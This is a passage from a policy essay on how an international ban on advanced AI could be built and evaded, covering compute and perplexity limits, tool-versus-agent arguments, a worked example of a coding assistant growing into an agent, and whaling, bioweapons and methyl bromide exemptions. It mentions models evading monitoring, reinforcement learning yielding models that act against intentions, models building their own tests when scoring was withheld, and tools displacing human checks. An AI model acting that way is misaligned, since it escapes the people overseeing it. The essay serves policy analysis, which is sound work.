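Even if regulators lowered the limit on time, it would miss capability that developers can add with little or no training compute. One way to add it is through inference-time compute, which a model uses while it answers. A model that works through a hard problem for an hour, trying several approaches and checking them, usually does better than one that answers at once. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such "reasoning" models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute for the main stage of training, although each answer became much more expensive.

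Controlling a model's thinking time would be harder than controlling its training. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model became dangerous only with enormous amounts of thinking time, it would need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But they would still have to find out what the model was working on, whereas to enforce a training limit they only have to tell training from ordinary use.

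Fine-tuning, a short extra course of training on selected examples, can also change a model's abilities. A developer might fine-tune a general programming model on records of successful break-ins. Regulators can add this compute to the model's total, but it is often too small to change the total much. A company that stopped its main run at 9 × 10^23 FLOP would still have 10^23 left under the threshold, which is enough for a great deal of fine-tuning.

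In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, which takes much less compute than learning the same skills from scratch. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with answers written by its R1 model. Under a ban, the most useful models to imitate would be those that companies had trained before it took effect, perhaps with a hundred times the compute that the treaty allowed. A small model trained on their answers could stay within the limit and still gain some of their skills. Officials could count the larger model's compute as well, but AI systems have written so much of the text now online that almost every new model learns from them to some extent. The rule would need a cut-off, and companies would argue about where to put it.

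### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that avoids part of the problem. AI companies would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so their proposal would pace development rather than ban it, though a ban could use the same measure.

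Perplexity expresses loss on a more intuitive scale. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model might reach 5. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Testers calculate perplexity on text the model has not seen, after pretraining (the main stage of training) and before any later stages.

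Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity does not loosen as pretraining methods improve, which is a large advantage. A company whose methods became three times as efficient would reach the limit with about a third of the compute and have to stop there. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency rather than more compute.

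Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage based on practice and rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his main examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should have made it more capable, but it scored 137 against o3's 149. A perplexity limit set between those two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

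Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training to make the perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether an unusual way of dividing text into pieces was a trick or an honest design choice. That uncertainty would let a limit erode through reinterpretation, as auditors accepted one odd design after another.

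He also worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong if perplexity is the only limit, but much weaker if it is used alongside a compute limit. A compute limit can include reinforcement learning, and a perplexity limit does not loosen when pretraining becomes more efficient, so each covers part of what the other misses. Neither limit would capture gains from more efficient reinforcement learning or longer thinking time. Kaplan would therefore also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These properties are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure,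 and officials would have more room to decide which result should count.

Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit despite its flaws, but they warn that companies could keep discovering better methods that the limit stops them from using. Anyone who then broke or relaxed the limit could catch up very quickly, and thieves could also steal the methods. Under a fixed compute limit, better methods make models more capable gradually, whereas under a perplexity limit the unused improvements accumulate, so a single decision to loosen the limit could have a much larger effect.

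### Fixed, scheduled and discretionary limits

Whatever a limit measures, a treaty also has to settle how the limit can change. If the number is fixed, nobody can raise it without a public amendment, which protects against deliberate loosening. But if methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that wanted a compute limit ten times higher could get the same effect by waiting about two years.

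A schedule could cut the limit automatically, for example by two-thirds every January. The easiest way to loosen it would be to postpone a cut. Skipping one year would leave the limit three times as high as planned, even though it sounds much milder than raising the limit. The schedule could also assume the wrong rate of improvement. If methods became six times as efficient each year, the largest legal run after five years would be equivalent to a run at 32 times the original limit with the original methods. If they became only 2.1 times as efficient each year, the limit after five years would be about six times stricter than necessary, and companies would have a good case for suspending the cuts.

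Officials with discretion could respond to a sudden discovery that no one could have built into a schedule. Under Miotti's treaty, member states would review the main limit at least once a year. A new international agency could adjust the limit, or lift it on compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But officials can loosen a discretionary limit by choosing a low estimate of progress, or by putting off the decision until they have better data. OpenAI's proposal also depends on discretion, because someone has to judge when safeguards are sufficient. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not say who would decide. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

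The safest arrangement is probably a schedule of cuts to the limit that takes effect by default. Officials could speed up the cuts but could delay one only with a vote of the member states. Each year, they could check the assumed rate of improvement by training the best model they could within the current limit and comparing it with a reference model from the treaty's first year. If the new model was clearly better, the limit would have to fall faster. To do this well, inspectors would need the companies' latest methods, which many governments would like to steal from them.

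Lowering the limit would also affect people who had done nothing to make AI more dangerous. A hospital group might legally train a scan-reading model in the first year but be barred from training its replacement in the fifth, if new methods had improved general assistants more than medical imaging. Officials would therefore receive more requests for exemptions as they lowered the limit to keep up with better methods.

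## Permitted tools that become general systems

A compute limit applies equally to a hospital's scan reader and a general assistant, so a ban also has to describe the tools that stay legal. The simplest way is to define them by task. A licence might allow a program only to read chest X-rays, and an inspector could check this by giving it other tasks. But every new use would need a new licence, so a country with thousands of AI products would need thousands of licences.

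A limit by sector is easier to administer, and the MIRI draft's exemptions for medical systems and self-driving vehicles work partly this way. But such a limit restricts who uses a model more than what the model can do. If a hospital buys a general assistant to write discharge letters, the assistant is legally a medical tool, even though it could also draft contracts or break into computers.

### Aguirre's three properties

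In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes judging a system by its properties. He defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the most acute dangers arise when all three are high. Only people now have all three, so a system that also had them could replace people wholesale.

A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots do. It is strong in generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones the developer never trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 was general in this sense, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is not. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at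 the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does. A general system must match them across a broad range of tasks, which GPT-4 did not.

Aguirre sorts systems into five tiers, mostly by how many of these properties are strong.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
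| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any model above 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

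Aguirre would ban only the top tier outright, and its training limit is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's. His proposal therefore relies mostly on its rules for tier 3. He would also make developers of tier 3 systems liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, and he hopes most would drop such systems until they could make them controllable. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

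Aguirre would still permit many systems, which he calls "Tool AI", including research tools and advanced coding assistants. He would also allow general systems that answer questions but do not act, and general systems at a human level. He accepts that a narrow tool can be dangerous, and would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it never acted alone.

Unlike a limit by task or sector, this scheme depends on what a system can do rather than on what its developer calls it. It also covers hidden abilities, because a system counts as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks. Its weak point is that it counts properties, so a developer whose system is strong in all three can drop a tier by winning an argument about only one, and would pick the easiest. It might argue that the system is passive because a user confirms each action, or narrow because it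 serves one industry. Aguirre also admits that trying hard to increase any one property tends to increase the others.

### Four routes from a tool to a general system

The most obvious route is for a developer to keep adding functions to a permitted tool. A translation program might gain a button that summarises the text, then one that drafts a reply, then one that looks up facts for the reply. If the developer built the program on a general language model, these updates may only remove restrictions on what the model could already do. Testing the underlying model would have revealed a general system in the first version, but an official who reviewed only the new buttons would see a series of small changes to a translation program.

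A developer can also add autonomy without changing the model, by giving it a memory, a web browser and a simple program that feeds each result back and prompts it for the next step. How much such a system can do alone depends on its reliability. Aguirre points out that a task of 20 steps needs about 97 per cent reliability at each step to succeed half the time. At 99 per cent per step, the system has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, about 690. These figures assume that it can't notice and repair its own mistakes. Still, a modest gain in accuracy could turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that works alone for long stretches, without adding any feature for a regulator to review.

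Even a tool that only makes plans might end up acting on them. *Tools want to become agents* considers an owner who asks such a tool for the most effective way to reach a goal. The best plan may be to put the tool in charge, because it is the most capable resource the owner has.

Several narrow tools can also form a broader system. One might search the scientific literature, another propose experiments, a third write the code and a fourth interpret the results. A user could link them with a short script, and no company would have built a general system. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes an automated research loop on robot navigation that already divides work this way, giving restricted jobs to specialised subagents. Aguirre welcomes some combinations, because people can inspect what passes between the parts. His definition of compute also offers a way to measure them, because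 it adds up the compute of every neural network that contributed to an answer, but a regulator that licensed each product separately would not see that total.

The last route needs no change in the tool, because the tool's permitted field is programming or AI research. Restricting a tool to one field is meant to keep it out of the others, but people in those fields do much of their work with software, and AI is also built with software. A coding tool that never left its field could write the training code for a general system. The US and British bills therefore restrict automated AI research separately. Aguirre suggests forbidding systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but he does not specify how much a permitted coding assistant could help with AI research.

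### One coding assistant and six updates

An invented example shows how these routes can combine. When a ban takes effect, a company gets a licence to sell software firms an assistant that "writes and corrects computer programs". The first version completes lines of code as a programmer types. The company updates it once a year.

| Update | What changes | Limits that first catch it |
|---|---|---|
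| 1 | It writes whole functions as well as an expert programmer | None |
| 2 | The company replaces its small code model with a leading general model, which remembers the project and runs tests. The programmer approves each action | Aguirre's tier 3, on a strict reading. A compute limit, if the new model exceeds it |
| 3 | It works through a list of jobs overnight, and the programmer approves only the results | A rule that a person must approve each action |
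| 4 | It writes the contracts, budgets and emails that go with a software project | The limit by task. Aguirre's tier 3, on a lenient reading |
| 5 | It assigns work to other licensed tools, such as a chip designer and a chemistry simulator | A rule that covers combinations of tools |
| 6 | AI developers use it to choose and run experiments that improve its own successor | A ban on automated AI research |

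On a strict reading of Aguirre's scheme, all three properties are strong at update 2. The general model can do many expert jobs besides programming, and a user could probably remove the approval step with a small change to the settings. A lenient reading considers only the product as sold, which becomes autonomous at update 3 and general at update 4. Testing the product instead of the model would therefore allow two more years of development.

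The task limit should cover update 4, but the company could argue that writing a program includes the related paperwork. If officials agreed, that limit might never apply. The sector limit never applies under any interpretation, because every customer, including the AI developers, is a software firm. A compute limit that didn't cover update 2 would probably not cover the next three either, since they need little new training.

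The strict reading takes effect earliest but causes the most disruption. Developers already build leading coding assistants on general models, so officials who adopted it would have to ban popular products from the first day. They could instead allow the general model at update 2 and specify in the licence what the assistant may do unattended. Customers would keep a useful tool, but the ban would then rely on a software restriction that some customers would want to remove.

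### Drexler and Branwen on whether tools stay tools

The engineer Eric Drexler made a detailed case for bounded tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictures AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a defined job with limited time and resources. A service that designs bridges needs no lasting goals and no knowledge of unrelated subjects. Even the improvement of AI could be divided among separate services that propose designs, train them and test the results. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general system could do, without any single system pursuing its own aims. Drexler does not deny that people will build agents, which are systems that act on their own towards a goal. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

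Whether a world of bounded services would satisfy a ban depends on what the ban is for. If the danger comes from a single system with its own aims, bounded services would be much safer, and a ban should push developers towards them. If the danger comes from what AI can do in total, such as automating AI research or designing weapons, the services together would be as dangerous as one general system, and a ban on building "a system" could fail to cover them.

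In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that tools will stay tools. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who thought that even very powerful AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps calculates the best routes and displays them, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the answer.

Branwen objects that people want results rather than advice, and that having a person check the AI's work slows the process down. If human checks take half the time, even infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. The maximum speed-up is 1/h, where h is the share of the original time that people take. So the better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. The checks also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters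 at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007 the humans' own mistakes were increasingly losing them games, and their main remaining job was to prepare openings.

He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study and run its own experiments learns more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool.

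Language models complicate this second argument. They learned many of their skills by predicting fixed text, without acting, which suggests that a passive tool can be very capable. But Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after that training. If a model gains the ability to act as it learns to predict, a developer that wants an agent may only need to connect a passive model to other software.

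The economic argument has held up better. In 2025 Aguirre could still describe most AI systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something" (TWiT, *Beyond Tool AI*). Developers have since moved quickly towards agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to user demand and business sense. But this happened without a ban, and Branwen accepts that regulation can slow or stop the adoption of agents. Under a ban, his argument mainly implies pressure for exemptions, which would grow as the tools improved.

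Those exemptions could have a sudden effect. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that planning tools, though largely harmless on their own, would speed up progress once agents arrived. If a ban allowed such tools but forbade them to carry out their own plans, dropping that rule could bring years of progress at once, much as raising a perplexity limit could.

### Research divided between two models

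*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) split a general ability between AI models to measure how well AI systems choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. One model, the Researcher, decided what to try next but could not write or run the experiments. Another, the Coder, which was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Two more AI systems checked the experiment plans and the reports.

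Each pair worked on one of eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, and had up to 120 hours and 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The 24 human experts had the same limits and the same Coder, but no AI help in choosing experiments. The best Researcher, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert on each problem (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

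Jaffe and Sherburn then let Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its efficiency relative to the best experts was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, although the estimate is imprecise enough that splitting the job could have reduced its efficiency by about 30 per cent.

This partly supports Drexler, because the research did divide into separate jobs, which gave the monitors a natural place to check the work. But it also shows how a ban could miss a combination of permitted tools. A regulator might license a planner that runs no code and, separately, a coder that chooses no experiments. Together, the two licences would permit a system that beats experts at an important part of AI research.

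Both models in the experiment were general ones instructed to do one thing, so the results do not show that narrow systems could do either job. Instructions and missing information are also weak ways to confine such models. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two models they tested built their own tests in almost every run, though the models' efficiency fell by roughly half.

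A solo run also cost less, about $101 compared with $190 for the divided version with its monitors, so a company would have a reason to merge the jobs, as Branwen would expect. In the solo runs, Opus 4.8 worked inside Claude Code, which Anthropic sells as a programming tool, so a real coding assistant can already do some of what the invented one does at update 6.

TasteVal covers only part of research, however. People chose the problems and, in the main tests, supplied a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' solutions. None contained a component new to the scientific literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions. The results don't show whether a model could decide which problems are worth solving, so a ban that reserved this decision for people might still slow AI research.

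### A general model in a specialist's field

General models can also move into fields that once belonged to specialised ones. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 models can design proteins using only reasoning and code. In one laboratory test (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to make. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets.

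The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19 per cent, although some of its targets were different. GPT-6.2 also did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required structure. But a newer, unreleased OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7 per cent of its designs in that test, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion.

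Licensing such a model for a single field would do little to confine it. If a company licensed it as a programming tool, customers could still use it to design proteins without any update, because it designs them partly by writing code. An official would learn this only by testing the model outside its licensed field. Aguirre's definition of generality gives officials a reason to run such tests, whereas a sector licence would not.

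The results do not show that general models have made specialised ones unnecessary. Specialised models did part of the work in the binding test, so it does not show what GPT-6.2 could have achieved on its own. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) adds that the general models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and that memorised answers may have raised some of the benchmark scores. In these tests, general models took on specialised work, but no specialised model became more general.

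### Tools that stay narrow

AlphaFold is good evidence that a tool can reach expert level and stay narrow. It learned from protein data and predicts molecular structures, and no amount of improvement at that task would enable it to negotiate a contract. According to Aguirre, it needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

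Some scientific systems with more autonomy have also stayed narrow. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and automated experimentation* describes Adam, a robot from 2009 that planned and ran experiments on yeast, and a mobile robot chemist from 2020 that used each batch of results to choose the next experiments. They took over different parts of a scientist's work, and neither was a step towards a general scientist. But people built much of Adam's laboratory and knowledge specifically for yeast research, so Adam is weak evidence that tools built on a general language model would stay narrow.

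OpenAI's GPT-4b micro combines specialised and general AI. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* presents it as a specialised protein model, but OpenAI built it from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general model, and then trained it mostly on proteins. Aguirre expects similar hybrids under a compute limit. A developer might use half its compute for general training and half for one field, producing a system with superhuman skill in that field and near-human general ability. A sector licence for protein research would cover both AlphaFold and such a hybrid, although only the hybrid has general abilities that a later update could unlock.

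A licence for narrow tools could require developers to train them from scratch on data from their own field. Inspectors could check the data, and the tools would have little general ability for later updates to unlock. The rule would exclude many tools that need to understand ordinary language, such as one that reads doctors' notes. It would also do nothing about dangers within the permitted field. A virology model trained only on data about viruses might never become general, but it could still help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and its developers could truthfully describe it as a medical research tool.

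## Research and defence exemptions in older bans

A dangerous virology model sold as a medical research tool would raise the old problem of how to ban something while allowing it for approved purposes. The ban on commercial whaling still allowed whaling for science, the ban on biological weapons allowed research on defences against them, and the phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide let some farmers and shippers keep using it. One of these exemptions shrank almost to nothing, while others have lasted as long as the bans themselves.

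### Whaling for science

The exemption for scientific whaling is older than the whaling ban. When governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, they wanted to manage whaling rather than end it. Article VIII let any member government issue special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it thought fit. Whales killed under a permit were exempt from the convention's other rules, and the permit holder could sell the meat. In 1982 the members, meeting as the International Whaling Commission, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, but they left Article VIII unchanged.

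Japan at first used its right to object, which freed it from the moratorium. It withdrew the objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987. Until then it had made little use of the clause. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts 840 whales killed under Japanese permits in the 31 years before the moratorium. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, Japan's annual research catch rose from 273 in the first season of the new programme to 540 in 1995, after Japan had added a second programme in the North Pacific, and to 1,243 in 2005. The research hunts had killed about 17,600 whales by the time they ended in 2019.

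A government that wanted to hunt whales issued its own permits. The Commission's Scientific Committee reviewed and commented on each plan but could not refuse it. Members passed about 25 non-binding resolutions asking Japan to reconsider. Iceland used the same clause to kill about 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), Iceland exported most of the products to Japan, although the members had agreed that people should use them mainly where the whales were caught.

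The International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), a case Australia brought in 2010, sets out how the judges tested the exemption. They held that whether a hunt was for science could not depend simply on what the government issuing the permit believed. They asked whether the programme involved research at all, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable ways to achieve its stated aims. They declined to define science or to rule on whether Japan's research questions were worth asking. Neither selling the meat nor mixed motives among officials disqualified a programme, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

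Japan's second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, passed the first part of this test and failed the second. It set a target of about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the previous programme's, and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Its objectives largely overlapped with those of the previous programme. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on methods such as tagging and taking small skin samples. The crews caught only 103 minke whales in the 2012/13 season and never took a humpback. Japan kept the original targets, while maintaining that the smaller catches could still produce useful results. The programme had no end date, and after killing about 3,600 minke whales it had produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither about its stated objectives.

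The judges ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that it was inconsistent to call the programme scientific research and then deny that the permits were for purposes of research, and that reviewing research plans was the Scientific Committee's job. But a programme can include real research and still kill more whales than the research needs, and the majority's test was designed to detect that.

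The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits for JARPA II but did not forbid new programmes. Japan skipped one Antarctic season and then began another programme. The Institute of Cetacean Research, the foundation that ran the hunts, lists the new programme's target as 333 minke whales a year, far below the earlier 850. But the crews now met their target, and each season they killed about two-thirds more whales than the average for the last four seasons of JARPA II, when protest ships had disrupted the hunt. In 2015 Japan also withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, which made it very hard for another country to repeat Australia's case.

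Even with this exemption, the ban still restricted whaling. Whalers killed tens of thousands of whales a year worldwide in the early 1960s. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations Since the IWC Whaling Moratorium* (2007) counts 6,361 in the 1986/87 season, when several countries were still hunting under objections. The Commission's figures for 2018 add up to about 1,250, excluding traditional subsistence hunts. Japan's research catches averaged about 550 a year, a fifth of what it had taken in each of its last two years of openly commercial hunting. Norway, which kept its objection and so did not have to claim that its main hunt was for research, had killed about 16,100 whales by 2022, nearly as many as Japan killed for research.

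The exemption may also have kept Japan in the Commission for three decades. Japan left in 2019 and, as Hakai Magazine reports, limited its commercial hunt to its own waters. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to about 300 a year. Demand for whale meat had been falling for decades, and that decline and the loss of the Antarctic hunt probably explain the smaller catch better than restraint does. But the research programmes had kept ships, crews and buyers in place, and Japan resumed commercial whaling the day after its withdrawal took effect.

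### Biological research for defence

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). But *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that the ban covers biological agents only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Without an exemption like this, the treaty would have outlawed vaccine research.

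Each government decides for itself whether its work qualifies. The treaty has no inspectors and sets no numerical limit on quantities or laboratories. When Switzerland joined, it explicitly reserved the right to decide which equipment the ban covered. According to the ICRC, the United States objected that a state should not reserve such decisions to itself.

In September 2001 American journalists revealed that the United States had been making decisions of that kind in secret. Its defence and intelligence agencies had run several projects to find out what an enemy might be able to build, and in one they had copied and tested part of a Soviet weapon. Officials said the work was purely defensive and therefore lawful.

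The dispute was about how two paragraphs of the treaty fit together. The paragraph on biological agents contains the exemption for protective purposes. The next paragraph bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and it has no exemption for defence. Critics argued that copying a weapon was therefore illegal whatever the reason. Defenders replied that a copy built to test defences was not designed for hostile purposes. The text supports either reading, and no court or treaty body has ruled on it.

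The treaty gave other governments no way to learn about the projects. Members had agreed to exchange annual declarations about their defence programmes, but the United States had left these projects out of its declarations. In July 2001, weeks before the disclosure, it had also rejected a draft inspection agreement that members had been negotiating for six years. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

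Inspections would have helped, but they could not have settled every case, because the exemption depends on intent. A team developing a vaccine and a team preparing an attack may need many of the same materials, skills and buildings. The ICRC similarly notes that few pieces of equipment could be used only as part of a biological weapon. Inspectors can sometimes infer a purpose from the scale of the work or its funding, but a government can keep a defensive programme small or change its plans later. The Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme partly inside a civilian organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. This was a breach of the ban rather than an erosion of it, but the same exemption helped to conceal it.

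Secrecy makes this harder, but a government can have honest reasons for it, because publishing the results of defensive research may show an attacker where its defences are weak. If it publishes nothing, its rivals may assume the research is offensive and expand their own defensive work, which looks threatening in turn.

Nobody can measure how much research has taken place under this exemption. Budgets are a poor substitute, but US spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under a billion dollars in 2001 to several billion a year soon after, mainly because letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn. The increase reflects the government's fear and isn't evidence that it misused the exemption. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, although an independent review found that the scientific evidence alone could not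 prove the anthrax's origin. If the FBI was right, one person turned material held for defence into a weapon without any change in government policy.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations, raise the matter at a review conference or complain to the UN Security Council. The brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) lists nine review conferences since 1980, with a tenth due in 2027. At the Security Council, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Russia made the first formal complaint to the council in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. Russia's evidence persuaded few other governments, and the council voted down its proposal for an investigation. A right to challenge can therefore be abused, and it is weakest against the states most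 able to run large secret programmes.

### Methyl bromide for farms and ports

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi in soil, stored food and timber. It also damages the ozone layer, so members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the layer, agreed to phase it out by 2005 in developed countries and 2015 in developing ones. They allowed two large exemptions, which have had very different histories.

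A critical-use exemption is for users who have no feasible alternative. In the United States, a group of growers applies to the government, which decides whether to ask the other members for permission. EPA's *Methyl Bromide* notes that each round takes three years. An international committee of experts checks whether alternatives exist, what they would cost and whether existing stocks could meet the need. The members then approve a number of tonnes for a particular use in a particular country. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) allowed Australia to use 5.13 tonnes on packaged rice and 35.75 tonnes on young strawberry plants in 2007. The permission then lapses, and anyone who wants more must reapply.

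This exemption was large at first. Down To Earth (2004) reported that developed countries had won generous extensions by arguing that they had no economically viable substitute. The members approved 16,050 tonnes for 2005. The United States received 9,553 tonnes, or 37 per cent of its 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes, a figure given in *Other Regulatory Information*, a US government page. Someone assessing the phase-out in its first year might reasonably have concluded that the exemption had defeated it.

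The amounts then fell steeply. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists approvals of 6,990 tonnes for 2008, 2,343 for 2011 and 484 for 2014. They rose to 745 tonnes in 2015, when developing countries reached their own deadline and began to apply, and then fell to less than 4 tonnes for 2024. The only approval for 2025 was 2.85 tonnes, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada.

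The decline came mainly from governments asking for less, rather than from the committee refusing requests. For 2005, members approved 86 per cent of the amount governments requested. Requests fell in most years, from 18,704 tonnes for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes for 2025. Having to justify each request again probably encouraged this, as did a rule that governments should plan to avoid any increase. But researchers were also developing substitutes, and an international fund helped developing countries adopt them. Without substitutes, an annual review would probably have produced a much slower decline.

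The quarantine exemption covers gas used to stop pests from travelling with traded goods, along with some routine treatments before shipping. The treaty does not limit these uses. Governments report how much they use but need no approval. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, puts this use at about 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 25 years. Trade grew over that period, so the amount used per shipment may have fallen. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report* (2026) gives about 8,000 tonnes for 2024, roughly 2,000 times the critical-use approval for that year.

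Importing countries may require quarantine users to treat goods with methyl bromide, a constraint that strawberry growers do not face. But this explains only part of the difference. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel told the treaty's members that alternatives exist for most pre-shipment treatments, which make up about 35 per cent of the exempt use. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by capturing the gas and switching to other treatments, although it also moved some of the fumigation to India.

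Because only one exemption has a limit, it matters who decides which exemption covers a use. The United States is the only country that counts soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine, and it has some reason to, because infested plants can spread pests to other regions. Everywhere else, this was a controlled use that growers had to give up or justify each year. The Canadian nursery needed approval from the treaty's members to use less than 3 tonnes, while a 2009 estimate put US nursery use under the quarantine exemption at up to 1,476 tonnes. The Panel thinks the US figure has fallen since then but has no accurate data.

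A country can also clear itself of a possible breach by reclassifying a use. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), Sri Lanka reported using methyl bromide in 2024, when its limit was zero. It then corrected its report to say that the gas had been for quarantine and shipping, which brought it back within the rules. The first report may well have been an honest clerical error, but nobody outside Sri Lanka had to approve the new classification.

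Even so, the Panel reports that members have eliminated about 62,000 tonnes a year of other uses under the phase-out, several times what the quarantine exemption still allows. But atmospheric methyl bromide has fallen little or not at all since 2019, and the Panel expects no further decline unless emissions from quarantine or unknown sources fall.

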